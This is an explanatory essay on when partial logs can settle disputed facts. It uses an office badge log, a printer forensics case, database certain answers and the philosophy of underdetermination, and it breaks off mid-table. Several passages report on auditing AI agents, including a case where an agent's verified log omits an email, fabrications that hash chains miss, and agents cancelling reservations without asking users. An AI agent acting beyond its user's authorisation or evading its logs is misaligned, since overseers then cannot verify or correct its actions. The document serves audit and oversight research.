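# Can partially observed logs settle the facts they record?

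## What is a log, and when does it settle a fact?

A log is a running record of events in a system, such as badge swipes at an office door, payments through a bank or commands run on a server. People usually turn to logs because they disagree about what happened. But logs rarely contain everything, and two different courses of events can leave exactly the same entries. When that happens, people cannot determine from the log alone which one took place. Auditors have long dealt with this problem, and it now matters for AI agents too, programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending email or editing files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, and it gives logging as the main means of doing so.

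### A badge log and a question about noon

An office has two doors. A badge reader at the front door records the time and direction of each badge that passes, but the side door has no reader. One day, the log has two entries for Dana's badge, in at 09:00 and out at 17:00. Her manager believes she was out of the building at noon, but Dana says she was at her desk.

A *history* is a complete account of what happened in a system over a period, including what nobody recorded. In one history of that day, Dana arrives at nine, stays in and goes home at five. In another, she leaves by the side door at 11:40 for lunch and comes back the same way at 12:30. The *log*, or record, is the part of the history that a recording process wrote down and that is still available, so an entry that a server lost last week is no longer part of it. The *target fact* is the fact about the world that is in dispute,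 here whether Dana was inside at noon. The log contains only badge reads, and someone has to infer from them where Dana was.

That reasoning needs an *observation model*, an account of how events become log entries, including what the process records, how often it misses something, and how an entry can be false. For the office, a simple model assumes that the front reader records every badge that passes and the side door records nothing. A more realistic one would add how often people follow a colleague through on a single badge. Anyone who reads a log relies on some such model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a thermometer. A reading supports a claim about a patient's temperature only if certain claims about the instrument are true, even if the person using it has never thought about them. Similarly, a manager who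 concludes from the two entries that Dana was inside from nine to five is using a model in which the building has only one door, probably without noticing.

The *compatible histories* are all the histories that fit the simple two-door model and would have produced exactly these two entries. Under the stated assumptions, the log *settles* a question when the answer is the same in every compatible history. Otherwise, the question is *undetermined*. The noon question is undetermined because the day at the desk and the day with the lunch outing are both compatible with the log. The log does settle whether Dana's badge passed the front door before ten, since the answer is the same in every compatible history.

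So the same log can settle one question but not another. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories*, give an example with a device that operators can route to different channels. The visible log runs in time order from the beginning and contains one accepted command, at time 10, which routes the device to channel A. Nothing marks the log as complete. The log settles that the device used channel A first, because later commands can't change that. It doesn't settle which channel the device was on at time 20, because an unseen command may have sent it to channel B in the meantime. Someone who answers "A" to the second question may still be right, but Xue and colleagues count such answers separately from correct answers that the visible log determined. Dana's manager could likewise be right about noon even though the log doesn't settle it.

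Suppose the side door was locked all day and nobody can get through the front door without a badge read. The office then has a *completeness guarantee*, a justified assurance that every event of a stated kind in a stated period is in the log. Here it covers departures from the building between nine and five. This rules out the lunch history, and Dana is inside at noon in all the histories that remain. The two entries can't provide the guarantee themselves, because they look the same whether or not the side door was locked. Without it, even a front-door exit at 11:50 would not establish that Dana was out at noon, since she could have walked back in through the side door at 11:55. But a read at an inner door at noon would show that the badge was inside, with no guarantee about the rest of the day.

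All of this assumes that Dana had her badge with her. The log holds a badge number, so somebody must have kept the table that links this number to her on this date. A *binding* is a preserved link of this kind between an identifier in a log and the particular record, version or actor it refers to. Even a good binding identifies only the employee to whom the office issued the card, not the person who carried it that morning. A careful investigator would also want the entries' *provenance*, the recorded information on where they came from and how the system produced them, such as which reader and clock were used and who exported the file.

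A log can leave a question undetermined and still favour one answer. Suppose that on days when Dana goes out for lunch, she uses the side door both ways half the time. The front-door log is then certain to have no midday entries if she stayed in, and has a probability of one half of having none if she went out. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one claim is true than if its rival is, is therefore 2 in favour of her having stayed. Whether that is enough for the manager to act on depends on the *evidence standard*, the degree or kind of support that a claim needs before a given decision may rest on it. The *burden of proof* is the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. The standard and the burden let people reach a decision even though it remains possible that Dana went out for lunch.

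### Integrity, accuracy, coverage and relevance

People who call a log trustworthy may mean that it has any of four properties. A log has *integrity* if nobody altered it after the system wrote it, *accuracy* if its entries are true, *coverage* if it records every event of some kind, and *relevance* if its contents bear on the question at hand. A log can lack any one of these and still have the other three, and tools that secure one often don't help with the others.

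Integrity gets the most attention, perhaps because it is the one that cryptography can deliver. A common device is the hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the links that follow. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades integrity from no protection, through append-only logs and hash chains, up to digitally signed entries. If the office's log has signed entries, and an engineer tests the front reader and its clock and finds no fault with either, the log has both integrity and accuracy. The manager can then be confident that the badge went in at 09:00 and out at 17:00. The lunch outing is still just as possible, because it would have produced no entry to alter or falsify.

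*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents and lists completeness as a non-goal. The recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all events do. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a case in which a firm's agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log that passes verification. The log records three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, a separate system that all outgoing mail must pass through, records four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The valid signatures on the other three entries do not help determine which happened.

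In a test cited by Zhao, Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the records of an AI agent. A hash chain over the agent software's log of its own activity flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test is little help in estimating how often such failures occur in practice, but the limitation applies to any hash chain. A chain detects changes made to entries after they are recorded, so it cannot detect an event that was never recorded or an entry that was false from the start. For example, if a badge reader's clock runs an hour fast, every entry will have the wrong time and the log will still pass verification.

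Auditing standards also separate accuracy from coverage, but use different names. Auditing Standard No. 15 of the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company audits, uses "existence or occurrence" for the claim that recorded transactions took place. The international standard ISA 315, which Zhao takes as a model, distinguishes occurrence from completeness, the claim that every event was recorded. The two require opposite procedures. To check occurrence at the office, an investigator starts from the 09:00 entry and looks for evidence that the badge went through the door. To check completeness, she starts outside the log, for example by counting people at the side door and then looking for them among the entries.

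A log's coverage has to be stated for a particular kind of event. The front-door log records every front-door badge read but only some departures from the building, so "everything is logged" has no definite meaning unless it specifies the kind of event. Incomplete coverage also makes a missing entry hard to interpret. In another of Zhao's constructed cases, a storage migration has destroyed an hour of the log that should show whether a person approved an email. No approval appears in any surviving record, but reporting that nobody gave one would be an error, because the approval may have been in the lost hour. Nian and colleagues find the same ambiguity in their measure of how many phases of an agent's work a log covers, which cannot by itself distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that occurred but was not recorded. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase,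 and regard this as an open measurement problem.

A log must contain information relevant to the question, which is easy to overlook when the log is long and detailed. Suppose the badge readers at both doors record the time and direction of every passage but no badge numbers. Even if this log is accurate, complete and free of tampering, it cannot be used to trace Dana's movements on a day when other people came and went. An AI agent's log can fail in the same way if it shows that the agent called a database but not what it asked for or what came back. Nian and colleagues prove a small result for rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". If a field that the rule needs is missing from all the steps that could bear on it, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* asks auditors for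 evidence that is both relevant and reliable, and adds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. The manager could learn something about Dana's habits from another year of front-door entries, but not where she was at noon that day.

### Neighbouring problems

Reading more of a log can resolve some doubts. A manager who has read only the morning's entries does not know when Dana went home, but he will find out when he reads the afternoon's entries. Rereading the whole log will not settle the noon question, because both histories fit everything in it. Only evidence from elsewhere could separate them, such as a camera over the car park or a colleague who sat opposite Dana. Philosophers draw a related distinction when they study *underdetermination*, in which evidence does not determine what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of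 Scientific Theory* separates transient cases, in which the current evidence leaves the choice open, from permanent ones, in which all possible evidence would. A gap in a log may turn out to be either. A question is undetermined relative to a particular log and particular assumptions, so a second source may still answer it.

The same article has a textbook example that is close in structure to the badge log. You spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. You cannot have bought six oranges, which would have cost $12, but you may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and so on. In the terms used here, the number of apples is undetermined. But it is settled that the number is even, because the oranges cost an even number of dollars, which leaves an even number of dollars for $1 apples.

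In that example, several accounts fit the same evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls contrastive underdetermination. The better-known thesis named after Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine, holist underdetermination, is that evidence never tests a claim alone, because a claim yields predictions only together with many background assumptions. When a prediction fails, the claim or at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, but the failure does not show which. When astronomers found Uranus off its predicted path, they kept Newton's theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist.

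The office would face Duhem's problem if a colleague swore to having seen Dana in a café at noon on the day when the side door was supposedly locked. The manager would then have to decide whether the door was unlocked, someone else was carrying the badge, or the colleague was thinking of a different day. In the original dispute, no prediction has failed, so no assumption has to be blamed. The manager can grant every assumption about the reader, the clock and the badge and still not know where Dana was at noon. Larry Laudan objected that Quine's followers treat every logically possible response to the evidence as equally reasonable, when many are far-fetched. That is a fair complaint about someone who saves a theory by declaring a plain observation a hallucination, but it has less force here because going out for lunch by a side door is not far-fetched.

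Cosmology offers a closer parallel. In *On Under-determination in Cosmology*, Butterfield (2014) observes that philosophers usually ask whether evidence supports one general theory over another, whereas cosmologists mostly take their theories as given and ask which of the histories those theories permit is the true one. Similarly, the manager and Dana agree about how doors and badge readers work but disagree about what happened on one particular day. A second badge reader would have settled their disagreement, but a cosmologist may never be able to gather enough evidence. Butterfield reports theorems by the philosopher John Manchak, which say roughly that in almost every spacetime that general relativity allows, no observer, however long-lived, could make enough observations to rule out being in a very different one.

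One might go further and say that if nothing in the present shows where Dana was at noon, there is no fact of the matter. The philosopher Michael Dummett examined this idea closely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains that a realist holds that every sentence is determinately true or false even if we cannot discover which, while an anti-realist sees no guarantee of that. On one version of anti-realism about the past, statements about earlier events can be true only because of the traces those events have left. According to *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past*, Dummett himself found it repugnant that, on this view, past events are no longer part of reality once the memories and evidence of them are gone.

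Disputes over logs give a practical reason to share his reaction. On the trace view, if a manager erased the only camera footage and waited until everyone had forgotten the day, there would no longer be a truth about whether Dana was in the building at noon. The manager would therefore not be hiding the truth, and a finding against Dana could not be mistaken. People who argue over records assume instead that Dana either was or was not in the building at noon, and that the manager can be wrong about it even if nobody can ever show it.

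## When do different pasts leave the same log?

### The criterion

For a small system, anyone can check in four steps whether a log settles a question:

1. Write down the set *H* of allowed histories, which are the ones that satisfy the stated assumptions.
2. State the observation map *L*, which gives for each history *h* the log *L*(*h*) that it would have produced.
3. Take the log at hand, *ℓ*, and keep only the histories that would have produced it. These are the compatible histories, *C*(*ℓ*) = {*h* in *H* : *L*(*h*) = *ℓ*}.
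4. Answer the question *q* in each history that remains. The log settles *q* if *q*(*h*) is the same for every *h* in *C*(*ℓ*). Otherwise *q* is undetermined.

The observation map is a deterministic observation model, so each history has exactly one log. If a badge reader sometimes fails, one can treat the failure as part of the history. The question can be anything whose answer depends only on the history, such as "Was Dana inside at noon?" This excludes "Would she have gone out if the side door had been locked?", because its answer also depends on a history that did not happen.

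Suppose Dana enters the office through the front door at 09:00 and leaves through it at 17:00. In between, she may go out once, at 11:40, and come back at 12:30, through either door each time, so there are five possible histories.

| What Dana does at midday | Front-door log | Inside at noon? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in | in 09:00, out 17:00 | Yes |
| Goes out and back by the side door | in 09:00, out 17:00 | No |
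| Goes out and back by the front door | in 09:00, out 11:40, in 12:30, out 17:00 | No |
| Goes out by the front door, back by the side door | in 09:00, out 11:40, out 17:00 | No |
| Goes out by the side door, back by the front door | in 09:00, in 12:30, out 17:00 | No |

The manager's log fits both of the first two histories, so the noon question is still undetermined. Any of the other three logs would have settled it. The log with two exits in a row would also have settled how Dana came back, even though it doesn't record her return, because nobody can leave twice without coming back in between.

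These results depend on which histories are listed. If the list also included the quick return by the side door at 11:55 mentioned earlier, the log with two exits in a row would no longer settle the question. A log can therefore seem to settle a question only because nobody thought of a history that gives the other answer.

A log may also fit no allowed history. A single badge read at 03:00 would be an example, since Dana never passes the door at that hour in any of the histories above. Gladyshev, in *Probabilistic reasoning for digital forensics*, treats this case as a contradiction between the evidence and the model. Someone then has to find the wrong assumption before asking what the log settles.

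### An unseen command

Xue and colleagues apply the same criterion to the device log described earlier, in which the only visible command, accepted at time 10, routes the device to channel A. They compare a history that ends there with one in which the device also accepts a command at time 20 routing it to channel B. The visible text is byte-for-byte identical in both histories.

| Question | No further command | Route to B at time 20 | Status |
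|---|---|---|---|
| Which channel did the device use first? | A | A | Settled |
| Which channel is it on at time 20? | A | B | Undetermined |
| Which accepted route came last? | A | B | Undetermined |
| How many accepted routes were there? | 1 | 2 | Undetermined |

Two histories compatible with the log are enough to show that a question is undetermined, if the answer differs between them. To be settled, a question must have the same answer in every compatible history, so finding two that agree is not enough, since a third might differ. The first channel is settled because any unseen command must come after time 10 in every compatible history. The log also settles that at least one route was accepted, but not exactly how many.

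Because of this asymmetry, Xue and colleagues label a partial log "unclassified" when they have neither a proof that it settles the question nor a pair of histories with different answers. In one part of their study, they searched for such pairs by changing the outcome of a single command. This showed that 1,036 of 1,440 combinations of partial log and question were undetermined, and left 404 unclassified. When they also tried adding hidden commands, they found pairs for the remaining 404, so all 1,440 were undetermined.

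A marker that declares the log complete would settle all the questions in the table. So would a fully visible entry dated after time 20, because a log in time order with no gaps cannot then be missing anything at or before time 20. That entry would not help someone who had only a few search results from the log, since other entries could be missing between them.

The reader must also have grounds for the assumptions used to interpret the log. In a later part of the study, the readers were language models, which mostly named an answer even when the log did not determine one. Every history contained exactly 24 distinct commands, but Xue and colleagues did not tell the models this, so a model that counted 24 commands could not conclude that nothing was missing. The researchers therefore define the compatible histories using only the guarantees they disclosed.

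### Why a better way of reading the log does not help

Suppose two allowed histories, *h* and *h′*, produce the same log *ℓ*, but a question *q* has different correct answers in them, so *q*(*h*) ≠ *q*(*h′*). Any fixed rule *r* that takes a log and returns an answer will return *r*(*ℓ*) in both histories. That answer cannot equal both *q*(*h*) and *q*(*h′*), so the rule is wrong in at least one of them.

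The proof's only assumption about the rule is that the same log always leads to the same answer, so the proof applies equally to an experienced investigator with settled habits, a statistical model and a piece of software. A rule that can return "undetermined" avoids the error only by not choosing between the answers.

Guessing at random does not help much. Suppose a rule, given the manager's log, gives the answer "inside" with probability *p* and "outside" otherwise. It is wrong with probability 1 − *p* if Dana stayed in and *p* if she went out. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. The manager cannot tell from this how often he will be wrong in practice. If Dana hardly ever goes out, always answering "inside" will be right on most days, but wrong on every day she leaves by the side door for lunch.

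Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, built pairs of runs that differ but leave the same log, using the records of AI agents that share a memory. In one pair, the agents had to restore a secure encryption setting and keep it in place until a deadline. Both runs recorded the same repair, but in one a later rollback undid it. After the researchers removed the evidence of the rollback, the records were identical, even though only one run had met the requirement.

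Yu and colleagues did this with 450 pairs, of which human annotators judged 398 to have opposite correct verdicts. Only 4 of the 398 were indistinguishable at first, but 328 were after the researchers removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether a message reached its recipient. Restoring the evidence made 321 of those 328 distinguishable. Because the researchers chose what to remove, these figures don't show how often ordinary logs have this problem. Restoration was also likely to work in the encryption example, because the restored field recorded whether the repair was still active at the deadline, which is close to recording the verdict itself. But the rest of each record remained correct after the removals, so a check for false entries would have found nothing wrong.

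A similar limit applies to actions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, consider an AI agent that a user asks to cancel a customer's flight reservation. The agent's search tool returns only the first match, whether one reservation fits the name or two. If nothing the agent can look up differs between these two situations, it must be equally likely in both to cancel without asking the user first. If the search results differ slightly, the two probabilities can differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of what the agent could see in each situation. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of possible observations.

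The paper tested 36 agents on 16 tasks of this kind. With the first-match search, the agents acted in 80% of runs when one record matched and in 79% when two did. Instructing them to do only what the user's words authorised made most agents act much less often when one record matched. But it did not make them better at distinguishing the two cases, and each agent's rate with one record stayed within 9 percentage points of its rate with two. To distinguish them, the agents needed a search tool that revealed the second record.

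### More evidence and fewer histories

More data from the front door would not help the manager determine whether she went out by the side door. Badge times to the millisecond, a backup of the log from another server, and footage from a camera above the reader would each be the same whether or not she did. The camera is a different kind of instrument from the reader, but it doesn't record the side door either. A new source can separate two histories only if it would have produced different data in them.

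More data from the same channel sometimes helps. A later entry in the device log can rule out unseen commands before time 20. At the office, the backup might contain a 12:30 entry that the main server lost, which would show that Dana had been out.

As long as the assumptions stay fixed, new reliable evidence can rule out compatible histories but can't add any. If a second source gives the result *m*, the histories that fit both sources are the members of *C*(*ℓ*) that would also have produced *m*. A question the first log settled therefore stays settled, with the same answer, and a question it left undetermined may become settled.

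Both conditions matter. An unreliable second source may rule out the history that actually happened, and some discoveries change the assumptions. Suppose the manager learns that the front reader was broken from 11:00 to 13:00. He now has to put back histories he had excluded, such as a lunch outing by the front door. Although he knows more than before, he can no longer say that Dana's badge did not pass the front door at midday.

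Losing part of a log can only enlarge the set of compatible histories, but some questions can still be answered. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) describes a system that checks whether an AI agent met several obligations at once, with a third verdict for cases that the evidence doesn't resolve. Suppose an agent handling a refund must move the money exactly once and change only the authorised order. If the payment records establish that it sent the money twice, an assessor can conclude that it broke its obligations even if the order history is missing. To establish that the agent complied, the assessor would need evidence on both points.

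### The ACME printer

In *A hypothesis-based approach to digital forensic investigations*, Carrier describes the goal of a digital investigation as making valid inferences about a computer's history, much of which investigators can observe only indirectly. The field's best-known small example is a dispute over a printer, which Pavel Gladyshev and Ahmed Patel analysed in 2004. James, Gladyshev and colleagues reanalysed it with a revised method in *Analysis of Evidence using Formal Event Reconstruction* (2013).

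Alice and Bob share the costs of a printer at a firm called ACME Manufacturing. Alice says that she never prints and should not have to pay for supplies. Bob says that he has seen her collecting printouts. Carl, the system administrator, asks the manufacturer how the printer works and learns the following:

- The printer stores each new job in the first free entry of a directory.
- It prints the first waiting job in the directory, then marks the entry as deleted but leaves the owner's name there. A later job can overwrite a deleted entry.
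- It accepts only one job from each user at a time.
- All entries are empty at the start.

Carl finds two deleted jobs in the directory, both Bob's, and the other entries are empty. At first this seems to support Alice, since her name doesn't appear.

Her account is impossible under these rules. The printer accepts a new job from Bob only after his last one has finished, so if only he had used it, all his jobs would have gone to the first entry and the second would still be empty. One of Bob's jobs reached the second entry, so one of Alice's must have been waiting in the first.

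The shortest history that fits the directory has six events. Alice submits a job, and Bob submits one while hers is waiting. The printer prints Alice's job and then Bob's. Bob submits another job, which overwrites Alice's name in the first entry, and the printer prints that job too. In longer histories that also fit, Alice may have printed hundreds of times. So the directory settles that she printed but not how much, which presumably matters for dividing the bill.

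James and colleagues reach the same conclusion by computing the possible histories. They model only the top two entries. Each can be empty or hold a waiting or deleted job from Alice or Bob, which makes 25 combinations. The combination changes when Alice submits a job, Bob submits a job, or the printer finishes one. Histories can be any length, but a finite automaton, in effect a diagram of states joined by arrows, can represent them all. The researchers keep the paths that start with both entries empty and end with the two deleted jobs that Carl found. All of these paths are consistent with Bob's statement that both of them printed. To test Alice's statement, the researchers remove every arrow on which she submits a job, which leaves no path to the two deleted jobs.

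They conclude that Alice must be lying, but the model supports only the claim that the printer received a job under her name. She may have forgotten it, or someone else may have used her computer. The result also depends heavily on the directory's starting state. The manufacturer can say that the directory was empty when the printer shipped, but not what happened to it afterwards. If the directory could have started in any state, both of Bob's deleted jobs might have been there already, and Alice's account would be possible.

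One can also start from an event and ask which observations would prove or refute it. Gruber, Humml and colleagues (2023) call an observation sufficient evidence for a past event if it shows that the event happened, and necessary evidence if its absence shows that the event didn't. They apply both ideas to the printer. Under the rules above, for example, a used second entry is sufficient evidence that Alice printed, and a used first entry is necessary evidence that anyone did.

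This is much harder for real systems. Each additional directory entry multiplies the number of combinations by five, so ten entries would have nearly ten million. James and colleagues say that this growth makes even the simplest real systems challenging to model. Hornung and Gruber (2026), in *From Clues to Causal Chains*, point out that formal models of this kind also require complete knowledge of the system. They propose borrowing methods from automated planning, but have so far modelled only simple examples. Mokhov (2013), in *Intensional Cyberforensics*, criticises the original approach for leaving out the credibility of witnesses, and adds weights for it. In the printer case, the original approach treats the manufacturer's description as either true or false, so an investigator who only half believes it cannot include that doubt in the model.

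### Certain answers in databases

A database with missing values raises the same problem, and database theorists use almost the same criterion. In the approach associated with *Incomplete information in relational databases* (Imieliński and Lipski, 1984), an incomplete database represents all the complete databases it could be. The *certain answers* to a query are the results the query returns on every one of those complete databases.

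Suppose a visitor table has two rows, and every visitor came in by either the front door or the side door. Dana's row lists her door as "front", but Priya's is blank because the receptionist forgot to record it. If someone asks who used the front door, Dana is a certain answer and Priya is not, because her blank might stand for "side". If someone asks who used the front or side door, both are certain answers, because Priya appears in the results however the blank is filled.

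Ordinary database software can miss the second result. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, comparing a blank with either "front" or "side" gives "unknown", so a query for people whose door is "front" or "side" leaves Priya out. The designers of SQL put speed first, and computing certain answers can be slow. For some queries the problem is coNP-hard, which means the time needed probably grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the database.

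Priya's absence from the certain answers about the front door does not settle that she used the side door. For that, she would have to be missing from the results in every possible completion of the table. The certain answers also depend on whether the table might lack whole rows as well as single values. If every visitor has a row, the table settles that there were two visitors, but if the receptionist sometimes forgot to add people, it settles only that there were at least two. A blank field is a milder problem than a missing row because it shows where something is missing.

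### The rigged-history objection

A sceptic could object that if an unseen lunch outing can leave the noon question open, so can a colleague who cloned Dana's badge or an engineer who typed both entries into the log at midnight. One can invent such a story for any log and any answer. If the allowed histories include all these stories, no log settles anything about Dana's movements. If the stories are excluded, "settled" may seem to mean only that someone chose a convenient list of histories.

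But the two-door model already allows for the lunch outing, whereas the sceptic has to drop an assumption to introduce the cloned badge. The objection therefore threatens the claim that logs sometimes settle questions, but not the finding that some logs leave questions open.

Some philosophers would reply that knowledge requires ruling out only the *relevant alternatives*. In Fred Dretske's 1970 example, a visitor sees a zebra at the zoo. Ordinarily, the visitor can know that it is a zebra without checking that it isn't a mule painted with stripes. Similarly, the manager could know that Dana's badge passed the front door at nine without checking for clones. Dretske accepted the awkward consequence that the visitor knows the animal is a zebra but does not know that it isn't a painted mule. The manager would likewise know that the badge was Dana's but not that it wasn't a clone.

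David Lewis avoided this in 1996 by letting the standard vary with the context. He held that a person knows something if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those they may properly ignore. But he also held that people cannot properly ignore a possibility they are attending to. The manager's knowledge would then disappear as soon as Dana's lawyer mentioned a cloned badge, even if there was no reason to suspect one. This is a serious concession in a dispute over records, where one side has a motive to raise such possibilities. Lewis also held that nobody may properly ignore what is actually the case, so if someone had cloned the badge, the manager never knew, however reasonable it was not to think of it.

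Someone also has to decide which alternatives are relevant. *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’* (Kotsoglou and Biedermann, 2026) examines this problem in ISO 21043-4, an international standard for interpreting forensic evidence. The standard lets an examiner state outright that, for example, a bullet came from a particular gun, if the examiner judges that the observed marks would be impossible under any alternative. The examiner is then claiming that the same gun fired the bullet in every history compatible with the marks.

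Kotsoglou and Biedermann object that examiners can't compare the bullet with every other gun. Examiners explicitly rule out a few alternatives and dismiss the rest without examination, and no agreed protocol says which ones are relevant. The number of alternatives they must rule out also depends on what is at stake, and Kotsoglou and Biedermann argue that courts should decide this, not examiners. They allow an exception for closed sets, in which an examiner can identify and check all the candidates. Even then, the examiner has to assume that the observations contain no errors. The printer dispute is close to a closed set if only Alice and Bob could send jobs to the printer.

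A different reply is that a log settles a question only relative to stated assumptions. One example is the claim that if the front reader recorded every badge correctly and nobody altered the entries, Dana's badge passed the front door before ten. The midnight forger is not a counterexample, because the forger altered the entries. The sceptic must instead argue that one of the assumptions is false or poorly supported, which is a more useful debate.

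This reply works only if the assumptions have independent support. The manager might cite an engineer's test of the reader, or the fact that only two people have write access to the server. He can't cite the log, which would look the same if someone had forged it. He also can't use Dana's presence at work as evidence that nobody cloned the badge, if her presence is what they are arguing about. And if security staff found a cloned card last month, he has to include a cloned badge in his list of allowed histories.

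Even on this reply, no log settles anything about the world without assumptions, and a conclusion is no more secure than the assumptions behind it. Other evidence supports those assumptions, but it depends on assumptions of its own, so people eventually have to accept something they haven't proved. Two people who start from different assumptions can both apply the criterion correctly to the same log and disagree about what it settles. But they will at least know what they disagree about, and they may be able to investigate it, for example by checking how easily someone could copy one of the office's badges.

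## Can later traces recover what a log missed?

If Dana went out for lunch by the side door, the badge log missed it, but she paid for her food, people in the café saw her, and her phone connected to a different mast. If she stayed in, her computer probably recorded the files she opened. The manager can look for these traces, even though nobody created them to show where she was at noon. What he can expect to find depends on how many traces an event leaves and how quickly they fade.

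### The argument from many traces

David Lewis (1979) imagined that President Nixon presses the button for a nuclear attack, but a tiny violation of the laws of nature makes the signal vanish on its way to the rockets. The press still leaves traces. Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, a tape has recorded the click, the wire is slightly warmer, and light carrying an image of his finger is on its way into space. Erasing every trace would take many more violations of different kinds, because cooling a wire is a different process from rearranging the magnetised grains on a tape.

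Lewis defined a *determinant* of a fact as a minimal set of conditions at one time that, given the laws of nature, are jointly sufficient for the fact. A fact is *overdetermined* at a time if it has two or more essentially different determinants at that time. Earlier events seldom overdetermine later ones; one exception is a death caused by two bullets piercing the victim's heart at once. Lewis thought later traces, by contrast, overdetermine earlier events to an extreme degree.

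An optimist about investigations can build on this as follows:

1. An event has many later effects of different kinds, and they spread out quickly.
2. A small part of those effects is enough, given the laws of nature, to infer the event.
3. Many different small parts would each be enough, so people could still infer the event after most of its effects had gone.
4. Investigators can find and read at least one of these parts.

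If all four premises hold, investigators can establish what happened even when the log missed it. Lewis did not need the last premise, because he was trying to explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the other way round. He granted that most traces are too faint or scattered for any human detective to read. The manager needs the premise because he has to find the receipt.

The philosopher Carol Cleland used Lewis's idea to defend sciences that study the past, such as geology and palaeontology. In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002), she rejected the view that they are inferior to experimental science. Her later article *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* argues that the asymmetry of overdetermination makes their methods rational. According to her 2012 essay for the education site SERC, researchers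 first propose several rival explanations for a puzzling set of traces, then search for a "smoking gun", a trace showing that one or more of the explanations account for the total evidence better than the others. Anderl (2015), in *Astronomy and Astrophysics in the Philosophy of Science*, illustrates this with the extinction of the dinosaurs, where a layer of iridium-rich sediment and a crater in the Gulf of Mexico pointed to an asteroid.

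A smoking gun in this sense doesn't have to settle the question. A card payment at the café at 12:05 would make the lunch outing a much better explanation than a day at the desk, but Dana could still have stayed at her desk and lent her card to a friend.

### Traces that nobody can read

A few effects may not be enough to infer the event that caused them. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, point out that even deterministic laws don't guarantee this inference, because two different pasts can lead to the same present state. For example, after a program resets a counter to zero, the counter reads zero whatever its previous value was.

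Adam Elga raised a different objection in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, arguing that Lewis's analysis fails for many ordinary irreversible processes, such as frying an egg. If we change the state of the molecules in the cooked egg and its pan very slightly, then use the physical laws to calculate backwards, we can get a past in which nobody cracked an egg into the pan at the time in question. That past is physically possible but extremely improbable, because heat and molecules would have to form a cooked egg by chance. The traces are therefore enough to establish what happened only if we also assume that no such coincidence took place. Investigators can safely assume this, so the objection is a bigger problem for Lewis's theory than for a search for a café receipt.

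In 2005 the philosopher Derek Turner raised an objection that matters more in practice. Natural processes destroy traces. Soft tissue rots before it can fossilise, erosion carries rock away, and heat and pressure transform what is left. The background theory that helps scientists read some traces can also explain why others are gone, so it can give them a positive reason to expect that a question will stay open. If the office camera records over its footage every 30 days and the dispute about Dana starts three months later, the manager has the same kind of reason to expect that the footage is gone.

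Optimists can reply that such predictions have a mixed record. Turner had predicted that nobody would work out what colour the dinosaurs were. In 2008, palaeontologists reported that fossil feathers can preserve melanosomes, tiny pigment-bearing structures whose shape is a clue to colour. Turner admitted that he was wrong, but denied that this did much to support optimism in general.

Anderl describes a similar reversal in astronomy. Microlenses are objects whose gravity distorts passing light. In 1989 Ian Hacking argued that if space was full of undetectable microlenses, astronomers could never separate the distortion from the real features of a distant source. Later theory showed that a microlensed source should brighten and fade in a distinctive way, and astronomers can now tell whether a microlens is present.

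In both cases the evidence still existed, and researchers learned to read it. The melanosomes had survived in the rock, and astronomers could observe new lensing events as they happened. Better methods can't recover a trace that has gone or repeat a single lunch break. But someone who predicts that a question will stay open for good has to show that every kind of trace has gone, including kinds nobody has thought of yet, which is much harder than showing that one camera won't help.

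Investigators can also learn about an event from things that are not traces of it. If all the cafés near the office were closed that day, Dana is less likely to have gone out for lunch, even though she didn't cause the closures. Similarly, Turner (2013) argues in *Historical geology* that important kinds of historical research don't involve searching for a smoking gun.

### How fast information decays

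Sober and Steel study traces that survive but keep changing. Suppose Dana's office has a sliding sign that reads "in" or "out", and the sign was correct at noon. Each minute after that, there is a 1% chance that a passer-by flips it, and nobody records the flips. The manager looks at the sign at 13:40 and wants to know what it showed at noon.

Let *m*ₙ be the probability that after *n* minutes the sign matches its noon position. It matches a minute later if it matched already and nobody flipped it, or if it didn't match and somebody did:

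*m*ₙ₊₁ = 0.99*m*ₙ + 0.01(1 − *m*ₙ) = 0.01 + 0.98*m*ₙ

Since *m*₀ = 1, the solution is *m*ₙ = ½ + ½ × 0.98ⁿ, so the sign's advantage over a coin toss shrinks by 2% every minute. The likelihood ratio in favour of the position the sign now shows is *m*ₙ/(1 − *m*ₙ).

The last column of the table gives the *mutual information*, the average amount one learns about one variable by observing another. For variables *X* and *Y*, it is the sum of *p*(*x*,*y*) log[*p*(*x*,*y*)/(*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))] over all pairs of values, and it is zero when *X* and *Y* are independent. The figures assume that "in" and "out" were equally likely at noon, so learning the noon position for certain would provide one bit of information.

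| Minutes after noon | Chance that the sign matches noon | Likelihood ratio | Mutual information (bits) |
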